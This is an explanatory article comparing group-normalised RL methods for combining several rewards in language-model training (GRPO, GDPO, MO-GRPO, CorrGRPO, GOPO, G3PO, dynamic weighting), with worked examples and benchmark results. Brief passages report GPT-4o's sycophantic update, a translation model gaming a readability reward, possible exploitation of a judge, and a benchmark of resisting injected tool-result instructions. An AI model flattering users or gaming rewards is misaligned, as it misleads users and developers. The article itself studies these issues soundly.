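Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, start with a very small case. A group has two rollouts, and each rollout can earn two rewards of 0 or 1, so its total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1 and +1 again. Totals of 1 and 2 also give −1 and +1. (The paper has ±0.71 because it uses the sample standard deviation.)

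The update is therefore equally strong whether the better rollout won on one reward or on both. Liu and colleagues argue that winning on both should produce a stronger update. One possible fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. The advantages are then ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026), an Apple study of image captioning, proves a more general point about rewards on a continuous scale. If the rewards are added before normalisation, GRPO gives the same advantage to any two replies to the same prompt whose rewards have the same sum. For example, a reply that scores 0.9 for knowledge and 0.1 for style gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.5 for both. This is true even if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

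### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises before it adds. It first computes a separate advantage for each reward k, comparing rollout i with the rest of its group:

A_ik = (r_ik − mean_k) / std_k.

It then adds these advantages:

S_i = A_i1 + A_i2 + … + A_im.

Finally, it normalises the sums over the whole batch, which contains the rollouts for every prompt in the training step:

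A_i = (S_i − mean_batch) / (std_batch + δ),

where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

In the two-rollout case, totals of 0 and 1 now give sums of −1 and +1, while totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2. The batch step preserves this ratio because the sums in each group cancel out, which makes the batch mean zero, so the step only divides every sum by the same number. This step is meant to stop the updates from growing as developers add more rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without it.

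*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalising first, with the same first two steps but no batch step.

For example, suppose a judge gives each of the four rollouts in a group a pass or fail for knowledge, style and safety.

| Rollout | Knowledge, style, safety | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −1.73 | −1.42 |
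| B | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| D | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

For GRPO, the totals have a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. B, C and D have the same total, so they get the same advantage.

Half of the rollouts pass on knowledge, so the standard deviation is 0.5, and GDPO scores a pass as +1 and a fail as −1. The values for safety are the same. Three of the four rollouts pass on style, so the standard deviation is 0.43, and a pass scores +0.58 and a fail −1.73. B gets 1 − 1.73 + 1 = 0.27, while C gets 1 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.58 and D gets −1 + 0.58 + 1 = 0.58.

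GDPO separates B from C and D, but leaves C and D tied. Rewriting the sum explains why:

S_i = r_i1 / std_1 + r_i2 / std_2 + … + r_im / std_m − a constant for the group.

Within a group, GDPO still takes a weighted sum of the rewards, weighting each by the inverse of its spread. Here, knowledge and safety each have a weight of 2, and style has a weight of 2.31. B is the only rollout that fails on style, which has the largest weight. C and D differ only in that C passes on knowledge and D on safety, which have equal weights.

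For a pass-or-fail reward that a share p of the rollouts earn, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). GDPO's weight is the inverse of this. It is lowest, at 2, when half of the rollouts pass, and rises as either passes or failures become rare, reaching 4.13 in a group of 16 with a single failure. If every rollout gets the same score on a dimension, that dimension contributes nothing, so GDPO cannot help with the criteria that Xia and colleagues call unexplored, which no rollout satisfies.

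### Whether GRPO loses information

If a developer wants to maximise the sum of the rewards, rollouts with equal sums should get equal advantages, though Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the reward signal. The ideal policy for a weighted sum also leaves the relative probabilities of such rollouts unchanged. A developer who would rank B below C doesn't want an equally weighted sum, and could change the reward instead of the algorithm.

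GDPO also combines several scores into one number, so it can produce ties too. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Contrary to what the paper says, GDPO's are all zero too, because the normalised values are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) for one reward and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) for the other, which cancel exactly. The same happens whenever two pass-or-fail rewards add up to the same total for every rollout.

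The paper also counts the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces many more than GRPO, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation. These finer distinctions are useful only if they match something the developer cares about, which the count doesn't measure.

The complaint about totals of 0 and 2 is stronger. To maximise the average total, training should subtract a baseline from each reward but not divide by the group's standard deviation. A prompt on which one rollout scores two points higher than the rest should have twice the effect of a prompt on which it scores one point higher, and GRPO's division removes this difference. But the division changes only how much each prompt counts, and GRPO still favours rollouts with higher totals within each prompt.

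GDPO also makes the relative weight of knowledge and style vary from prompt to prompt and change as the policy improves, so no fixed weighted sum of the rewards describes what GDPO maximises.

Dividing each reward by its spread changes the rewards' relative weights. Whether the new weights are better depends on why the spreads differ. If one reward runs from −3 to 3 and another from 0 to 1, the difference may only reflect the units, in which case dividing by the spread is sensible. But if a reward has a small spread because the replies are almost equally good, dividing by that spread magnifies noise.

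Suppose a judge gives four replies the following scores.

| Reply | Knowledge | Style | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.70 | −1.01 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.71 | −0.99 | 0 |

The differences of 0.01 in style have little effect on the advantages in GRPO. GDPO gives them the same weight as the differences of 0.8 in knowledge, so the knowledgeable reply 2 gets the same advantage as the ignorant reply 4. Pass-or-fail rewards avoid the most extreme version of this problem because their spread is never tiny unless it is zero, but judges' graded scores for dialogue can have a tiny, nonzero spread.

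### GDPO on tool calling and maths

Liu and colleagues' first experiment was on tool calling, in which a model writes requests to external programs. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. One reward was 1 if the response had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other ran from −3 to 3 and measured how well the requests matched the correct ones. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-calling benchmark.

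| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

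GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, by 2.6 and 4.3 points with the smaller model and by 1.7 and 0.6 points with the larger one.

The version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation is the closest of the three to simply maximising the sum of the rewards, yet it never learned the format. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the division can make training unstable. The scale of the rewards may also have contributed. Suppose the rollouts for one question are equally correct but only half have the right format. Their totals differ by 1, so the advantages are ±0.5 without the division. On another question, half of the rollouts score 3 for correctness and half score −3, so the advantages are ±3. GRPO would give ±1 in both cases. Removing the division therefore gives the difference in format a sixth of the weight of the difference in correctness.

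The second experiment tested two competing rewards. A response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The team trained three reasoning models on 40,000 competition maths problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives results on the 2024 AIME, which showed the largest accuracy difference between GRPO and GDPO of the five test sets.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
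|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy (%) | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Over the length limit (%) | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy (%) | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Over the length limit (%) | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy (%) | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Over the length limit (%) | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO made the models' answers to AIME problems much shorter, but no model became more accurate than it was before training. Accuracy fell less than it did with GRPO, and hardly at all for the smallest model.

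On the other four test sets, GDPO beat GRPO by 0.5 to 4.5 points with the smallest model. With the two larger models, the methods were within a point of each other, and GRPO was ahead about as often as GDPO.

With both methods, the smallest model learned within about 100 steps to keep its answers short, and its accuracy fell during that time. Accuracy then recovered with both, but further with GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's accuracy started to fall again and its longest answers grew, while GDPO kept improving on accuracy and length. GDPO gives extra weight to rare failures, which would explain its better control of length if only one or two rollouts in a group were still too long by then.

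Liu and colleagues also trained a model on coding problems with three rewards, for passing tests, avoiding bugs and staying short. The reward for staying short was given only when the program was correct. The versions trained with GDPO and GRPO passed tests at nearly the same rate, differing by 0.7 points or less on four benchmarks. The GDPO version's programs had somewhat fewer bugs and were less often too long.

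### When one reward has a much larger spread

Ichihara and colleagues explain GRPO's behaviour by how closely each reward correlates with the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated with one another and the group is large, the correlation for reward k is

std_k / std_total.

Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so its correlations with the two rewards are 0.20 and 0.98, and training mostly follows the reward with the larger spread. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71. With m uncorrelated, normalised rewards, each correlation is 1/√m.

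The team tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters neglected accuracy in favour of readability, which had the larger spread. When asked to translate an English sentence into easily readable Japanese, it replied in simplified English, which scored 0.99 for readability. When the team trained the model to translate into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of outputs in other languages from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. The share was still 70.7% when the team used GRPO without the standard deviation.

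GPT-4o-mini compared each method's Chinese translations with the untrained model's, and preferred GRPO's 33.2% of the time and MO-GRPO's 71.7% of the time. Fixing an obvious flaw in the readability reward, by adding a large penalty for output that was not in Chinese, raised GRPO's win rate to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%, which closed most of the gap between them.

Fixed scales also worked. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation on older translation data and used these values throughout training. The model did not exploit the readability measure, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that each reward needs a reasonable scale but does not have to be normalised within every group. However, fixed scales must be measured beforehand, and the team found that they differ between datasets, which can make learning unstable.

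The paper's simulation shows when a large spread is misleading. A small network chose among 50 options, and three rewards measured the same underlying value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or failed on the two more precise rewards, while MO-GRPO learned all three. Nearly all of the spread in the noisiest reward was noise, so dividing that reward by its spread helped. In the earlier example, the noise was instead in the reward with the smallest spread, the graded style scores.

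Giving each reward equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged by training. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a reward model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close in length to a reference. With GRPO, a Qwen model's score from the reward model rose from 5.55 to 5.81, while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44, almost the same as before training. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for opposing rewards, but a developer who runs reinforcement learning presumably wants some improvement.

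According to the paper, equal weights are a poor choice if one objective, such as safety, matters more than another. Developers can multiply the normalised advantages by weights, as Liu and colleagues also do. Weighting the rewards before normalisation has no effect, because normalisation divides the weights out.

### Correlated rewards and CorrGRPO

The standard deviation of a total also depends on how the rewards move together. For two rewards with correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

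std_1² + std_2² + 2ρ · std_1 · std_2.

With more rewards, the variance of the total is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, including each reward paired with itself. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that GRPO's updates therefore depend on how the rewards are correlated. Suppose half of the rollouts pass on each of two criteria. If the same rollouts pass on both, the total has a standard deviation of 1, and a rollout one point above average gets an advantage of +1. If the two results are independent, the standard deviation is 0.71, and a rollout one point above average gets +1.41.

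When rewards conflict, this adjustment can become extreme. Suppose four replies have knowledge and style scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.9). The totals are 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.00, so GRPO gives the third reply an advantage of +1.73 for an extra 0.01 in style. The large differences in knowledge and style almost cancel in the totals, and GRPO magnifies the small difference that remains.

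Hu and colleagues see a different problem, which is that rewards with a large spread dominate the covariances. They keep the numerator of GRPO's formula and replace each covariance in the denominator with a correlation:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / √(sum of ρ_kl over all pairs k, l),

where R_i is the rollout's total reward and each reward has a correlation of 1 with itself.

In the example with rollouts A to D, knowledge and safety are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of −0.58 with style. The entries of the full correlation matrix sum to 0.69, and the square root of that sum is 0.83. The advantages are −0.90 for A and +0.30 for each of B, C and D. These are GRPO's advantages multiplied by 0.52, so B, C and D remain tied.

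Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for every group. CorrGRPO multiplies all of a group's advantages by the same positive number, so the update for each prompt has the same direction as under GRPO, apart from the KL penalty. The method changes only how strongly the policy learns from each prompt. It doesn't remove the magnification in the last example, where the third reply would still get about +0.84.

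Hu and colleagues trained four Qwen coding models on about 2,600 programming problems, using seven rewards. The figures are the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
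| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

CorrGRPO ranked first at every size even though it keeps all of GRPO's ties. So breaking ties does not seem to have been the most important improvement available on these tasks.

The gain may not come from the correlations either. The largest weight on any reward was 0.60, so the spreads were all small. If no two rewards are negatively correlated, CorrGRPO's advantages in these runs are at most about a third the size of GRPO's, which gives the KL penalty relatively more influence. Hu and colleagues observe that their method often kept the model's outputs more varied during training, and suggest that this helps explain its performance. Smaller updates could also have kept the outputs more varied.

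CorrGRPO also did well on a task with a more obvious conflict, in which agents had to complete a user's request while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the results of their tool calls. On a benchmark not used in training, a combined score for usefulness and security was 31.4 with GRPO and 47.9 with CorrGRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the score rose only from 57.4 to 58.6. Hu and colleagues did not include GDPO in this comparison.

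### Using ranks instead of scores

A reward model learns from comparisons, so it may order two replies correctly without measuring how much better one is. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, therefore discard the size of the rewards and keep only their order. In a group of G rollouts, the advantage of the rollout with rank k is

2 − 4(k − 1) / (G − 1).

GOPO gives the best reply an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly in between. Suppose a reward model scores four replies 9.0, 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9. GRPO's advantages are 1.73, −0.52, −0.58 and −0.63, so training discourages every reply except the best. GOPO's are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so training also reinforces the second-best reply. Using ranks protects training from one inflated score, but it also turns the small differences between the last three replies into large ones.

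Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GOPO and GRPO, using one of two reward models in each run. They then had GPT-5 compare the two methods' responses after the same number of training steps. For the largest model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the stage of training and the sampling temperature. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

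Some of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight rollouts, the average squared advantage is 1.71 for GOPO and 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues note that GOPO also moves the policy away from its starting point faster.

GOPO was designed for one reward, but ranks can also combine several without adding them. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) sorts rollouts first by whether the answer is correct, then by the score from a process reward model, which evaluates the steps of the reasoning. It applies GOPO's formula to these ranks, and tied rollouts share their average rank. In a group of six with three correct answers, the wrong answer with the highest reasoning score ranks fourth and gets −0.4, even if that score is the highest in the whole group. In that case, using GOPO with the reasoning score alone would give it +2.

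On open-ended medical questions, Pronesti and colleagues got very different results for GOPO from Choi and colleagues. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the average rubric score over 2,242 questions was 48.1 for G3PO, 45.4 for GRPO and 19.1 for GOPO. But although all three models trained on multiple-choice medical questions, their rewards differed. GRPO used rewards for format and correctness, GOPO used rewards for format and reasoning, and G3PO used all three. GOPO's model was not rewarded for correct answers, and its answers to the multiple-choice tests were unparsable or inconclusive, so its low rubric score is weak evidence against ranking.

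The maths experiments are a better test because some of them changed only the formula. GOPO averaged higher than GRPO when the reward was the reasoning score (37.1 against 36.4) and lower when it was correctness (36.0 against 37.4). This fits Choi and colleagues' argument that ranks suit preference scores, although the differences are small and come from single runs.

When the team used both rewards, the method of combining them mattered more.

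| Method | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 |
| GRPO, weight of 0.8 on correctness | 39.5 |
| GDPO | 37.6 |
| G3PO | 42.1 |

GDPO was no better than a plain sum here. Pronesti and colleagues found that GDPO sometimes gave a wrong answer a larger advantage than a correct one in the same group. When the reasoning scores in a group are close together, normalisation inflates their small differences, as it did with the style scores. G3PO prevents wrong answers from getting larger advantages than correct ones by always ranking correct answers first.

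But G3PO relies completely on its checker. If the checker wrongly rejects an answer, that answer ranks below every accepted one, no matter how good its reasoning is. A maths checker rarely makes this mistake, but a judge of dialogue might make it often. Putting one dimension strictly first also makes sense only if no gain on the others could make up for a loss on it.

### GDPO and GRPO in later comparisons

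Later papers use both GDPO and GRPO on a summed reward as baselines for their own methods, so there was no particular reason to favour one baseline over the other. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes training a separate policy for each reward, compares the two baselines on science questions, tool calling, and helpfulness and safety. The table combines its results with those of Hu and Pronesti and their colleagues. Scores are comparable only within a row.

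| Source | Task and model | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 |
| Pronesti and colleagues | Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.5 | 37.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | Science, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.44 | 44.96 |
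| Liang and colleagues | Science, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.18 | 63.30 |
| Liang and colleagues | Science, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.71 | 68.01 |
| Liang and colleagues | Tool calling, correct format, Qwen2.5-3B | 64.43 | 93.81 |
| Liang and colleagues | Helpfulness and safety, Qwen2.5-3B | 3.26 | 3.20 |

The two methods are within a point of each other in seven of the ten rows. GDPO leads by 1.6 points with the largest coding model and by 3.5 with one of the science models, and it is far ahead on the format of tool calls. It also scored higher on both of Liang and colleagues' measures of tool-calling accuracy, with 36.4 against 27.8 on one and 52.1 against 51.3 on the other.

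Tool calling is also the task where Liu and colleagues' correctness reward had six times the range of their format reward. Normalising each reward separately should help most when the ranges are this uneven. A developer could get some of the same benefit by rescaling the rewards to similar ranges before training, as Ichihara and colleagues did with fixed scales.

The comparison may understate what GDPO can do, because Liang and colleagues' formula for it does the final normalisation over the group instead of the batch. If their code does the same, totals of 0 and 1 again produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, and the baseline lacks one of the features Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to have. It would still weight each reward by the inverse of its spread.

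The helpfulness and safety test is the closest of these tasks to ordinary dialogue, and its rewards came from reward models rather than a program that checks answers. Liang and colleagues describe the baselines there as "nearly indistinguishable". GRPO and GDPO both averaged 3.53 on one further set of prompts, and averaged 5.57 and 5.56 respectively on another. But Ye and colleagues found that GDPO's normalisation improved on GRPO for image captions, with judge-based scores for accuracy, coverage and language. Normalising each reward separately can therefore help even when a program cannot check the rewards, but it does not help on every open-ended task.

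## Choosing weights and changing them during training

Normalisation puts rewards on similar scales. A developer can then give a larger weight to a reward they care more about, but the model's behaviour often changes much less than proportionately, or only once the weight passes some threshold. Several recent methods therefore adjust the weights during training.

### When a weight makes little difference

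In the GDPO paper, Liu and colleagues varied the weights in their maths experiment, which had one reward for correctness and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. A lower weight on length should have let more answers exceed the limit.

Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of answers over the length limit. On AIME problems, the share shifted by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. Going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently raise it. The share rose clearly only at 0.25, with both methods on AIME but only with GDPO on the easier MATH benchmark.

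Liu and colleagues think this happened because one reward was much easier to earn than the other. A model can quickly learn to end its answers early, but learning to solve more competition problems is hard, so training maximises the length reward first under almost any weight.

On AIME, training with GDPO and equal weights raised the share of answers within the length limit from 14.4% to 99.8%, while accuracy fell only from 55.4% to 53.1%. If correctness has a weight of 1 and length a weight of w, the model scores 0.554 + 0.144w before training and 0.531 + 0.998w after, so the trained policy is better whenever w is above about 0.03. A policy between the two might score higher still, but even a weight of 0.25 leaves a strong incentive to keep answers short.

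GRPO can also cancel the weight. Suppose four rollouts all get a hard problem wrong, but two are within the length limit. Their rewards are w, w, 0 and 0, where w is the weight on the length reward. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any positive w. GDPO avoids this problem by applying the weights after normalising each reward, but its results barely changed at weights of 0.75 and 0.5 either. Liu and colleagues got more predictable control by giving the length reward only for correct answers.

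### An added reward in GPT-4o

A reward can also lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

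OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy directly.

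For example, suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Under the primary reward alone, the candid reply scores higher. If the developer adds user ratings with a weight of w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w is above 0.5, even though the primary reward's weight has not changed.

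The post-mortem doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, says more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The company's tests did not catch the shift. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so they share some of the new reward's bias. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

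OpenAI says that when choosing rewards it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published guidelines for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It says the relative weights shape the final behaviour, but does not publish them or explain how it sets them. DeepSeek published the weights it used for R1, which were equal, but those were for problems with checkable answers.

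### Larger rewards after progress

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two ways to adapt rewards during training. Their more practical argument is that models learn some objectives sooner than others, so fixed weights keep directing training effort to objectives the model has already learned. They also argue that fixed weights cannot reach every part of a Pareto front, but this matters little for language models because they can mix their responses.

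The first method uses hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies covers. With two objectives, each policy covers a rectangle with one corner at a reference point, here (0, 0), and the opposite corner at the policy's two scores. The hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once.

Policies A and C from the earlier table have knowledge and style scores of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). Their rectangles each have an area of 0.27 and overlap in a square of area 0.09, so the hypervolume is 0.27 + 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.45. Adding policy B, at (0.7, 0.7), raises it to 0.61, so B contributes 0.16. Adding D, at (0.6, 0.5), contributes nothing because D's rectangle lies entirely inside B's.

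After each training step, Lu and colleagues measure the policy's scores on a validation set and calculate its contribution, ΔHV, to the best policies so far. They multiply every reward in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. If the policy contributes nothing, the multiplier is 0.5. If it contributes 0.16, the multiplier is 0.74.

The multiplier is the same for every reward, so the relative weights stay as the developer set them. It should have no effect under the standard GRPO formula, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. However, Lu and colleagues report gains from using it with GRPO. In maths runs with half the weight on accuracy, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and the average answer shrank from 701 to 619 tokens. If those runs used the standard formula, the difference must be due to chance.

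The team also used REINFORCE and RLOO, two simpler algorithms that in their basic forms don't divide by the group's standard deviation. With these algorithms, the multiplier makes updates larger after progress. With REINFORCE, it improved accuracy, length and clarity together under two of three sets of weights, but lowered accuracy under the third. The multiplier did not reliably speed up training. Compared with training without it, policies reached the Pareto front 2.5 steps sooner with GRPO, but 1.7 steps later with REINFORCE and 1.4 steps later with RLOO, out of more than 60 steps.

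### Weights from gradients

Lu and colleagues' second method does change the relative weights. It calculates a separate gradient g_i for each objective and an influence score, the dot product of that gradient with the sum of all the gradients:

I_i = g_i · (g_1 + … + g_m).

It then multiplies each weight by exp(η I_i / μ), where η and μ control how fast the weights change, and rescales them to sum to 1. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others.

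In the earlier example of a model with two parameters, the gradient is (1, 0) for knowledge and (−0.5, 1) for style. The sum is (0.5, 1), so the influence scores are 0.5 for knowledge and 0.75 for style. With η/μ = 1 and equal starting weights, the new weights are 0.44 for knowledge and 0.56 for style. Style gains weight only because its gradient is longer, since the two gradients oppose each other equally.

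The team trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with three pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clear step-by-step reasoning. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The table gives results with GRPO, each averaged over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front.

| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Clarity (%) |
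|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 83.6 | 831 | 94.8 |
| Fixed and equal | 83.0 | 861 | 96.0 |
| Fixed (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) | 83.5 | 842 | 95.0 |
| Gradient-based | 83.6 | 650 | 98.0 |
| Fixed (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), hypervolume experiment | 83.7 | 650 | 97.0 |

The run with adaptive weights produced the shortest answers of the first four, even though it ended with the lowest weight on conciseness, so the weight was again a poor guide to the behaviour it produced.

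The last row comes from the baselines of the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate instead of one that shrinks during training. Fixed weights did almost as well in that experiment as adaptive weights did in this one. Much of the apparent benefit of adapting the weights may therefore come from a learning rate schedule that didn't suit fixed weights. Similarly, with REINFORCE, the adaptive run reached 80.2% accuracy and the best fixed run 76.4% in this experiment, but fixed weights reached up to 79.8% in the hypervolume experiment, with shorter answers.

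Lu and colleagues found that changing the weights did little to help when objectives truly conflicted. For two other instruction-tuned models, from Mistral and Meta, for example, shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

### More weight for lagging rewards

Calculating a gradient for every reward is expensive. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, propose a cheaper rule that needs only the mean and standard deviation of each reward in the current batch. It sets the weight of reward k in proportion to the coefficient of variation,

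CV_k = std_k / mean_k.

Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting gives a low weight to a reward that nearly every response earns, because that reward has a high mean and a small spread. The method can apply its weights to the rewards in GRPO or to the normalised advantages in GDPO. A developer can multiply these weights by fixed ones to express priorities.

The example below, based on one from the paper, treats four replies as the whole batch. The model has almost mastered style and is just starting to earn points for knowledge.

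| Reply | Style | Knowledge | GRPO advantage, equal weights | GRPO advantage with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, small differences in style hide the progress that reply 1 made on knowledge. The coefficients of variation are 0.02 for style and 1.73 for knowledge, so SAW gives knowledge almost 99% of the weight and reinforces reply 1. This is an improvement if reply 1's knowledge score of 0.04 is real partial credit. If a judge gave the 0.04 by accident, SAW reinforces noise in the knowledge score instead of noise in style.

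GDPO has already divided each reward by its spread, so multiplying by the coefficient of variation roughly cancels that division. If the spread within a group is similar to the spread in the batch, this leaves a weight of about 1/mean. GDPO with SAW therefore gives the most weight to the reward with the lowest average, as long as rollouts still differ on it. The weights also depend on where each reward's scale starts. He et al. shift rewards that can be negative so that they start near zero, and acknowledge that this can shrink the differences between coefficients.

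The team tested the rule on tool calling, using the same two rewards as Liu and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on a newer version of the same benchmark, averaged over four evaluations. "Gradient-based" is Lu and colleagues' second method.

| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient-based | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
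| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |

SAW was best in every row, but its lead over equal weights ranged from 0.08 to 1.04 points. It added less than 3% to the time per training step, while gradient-based weighting added 159% to 189%.

With equal weights, the model learned correctness within about 30 steps and format only later. SAW helped it learn format faster. He et al. attribute the order to different learning speeds, but under GRPO the wider range of the correctness reward would also have favoured learning correctness first.

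A judge scored summaries of Reddit posts out of 10 for quality and out of 10 for conciseness. SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same judge supplied the training rewards, so some of these gains could come from exploiting its errors.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress against the highest score a reward can give. The saturation of reward k is

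s_k = (mean_k − min_k) / (max_k − min_k),

where min_k and max_k are the lowest and highest possible scores. The method starts with GDPO's normalised advantages and multiplies each one by

w_k · (1 − s_k)^γ,

where w_k is the developer's weight and γ sets how strongly saturation reduces it. If γ is 0, the result is ordinary GDPO.

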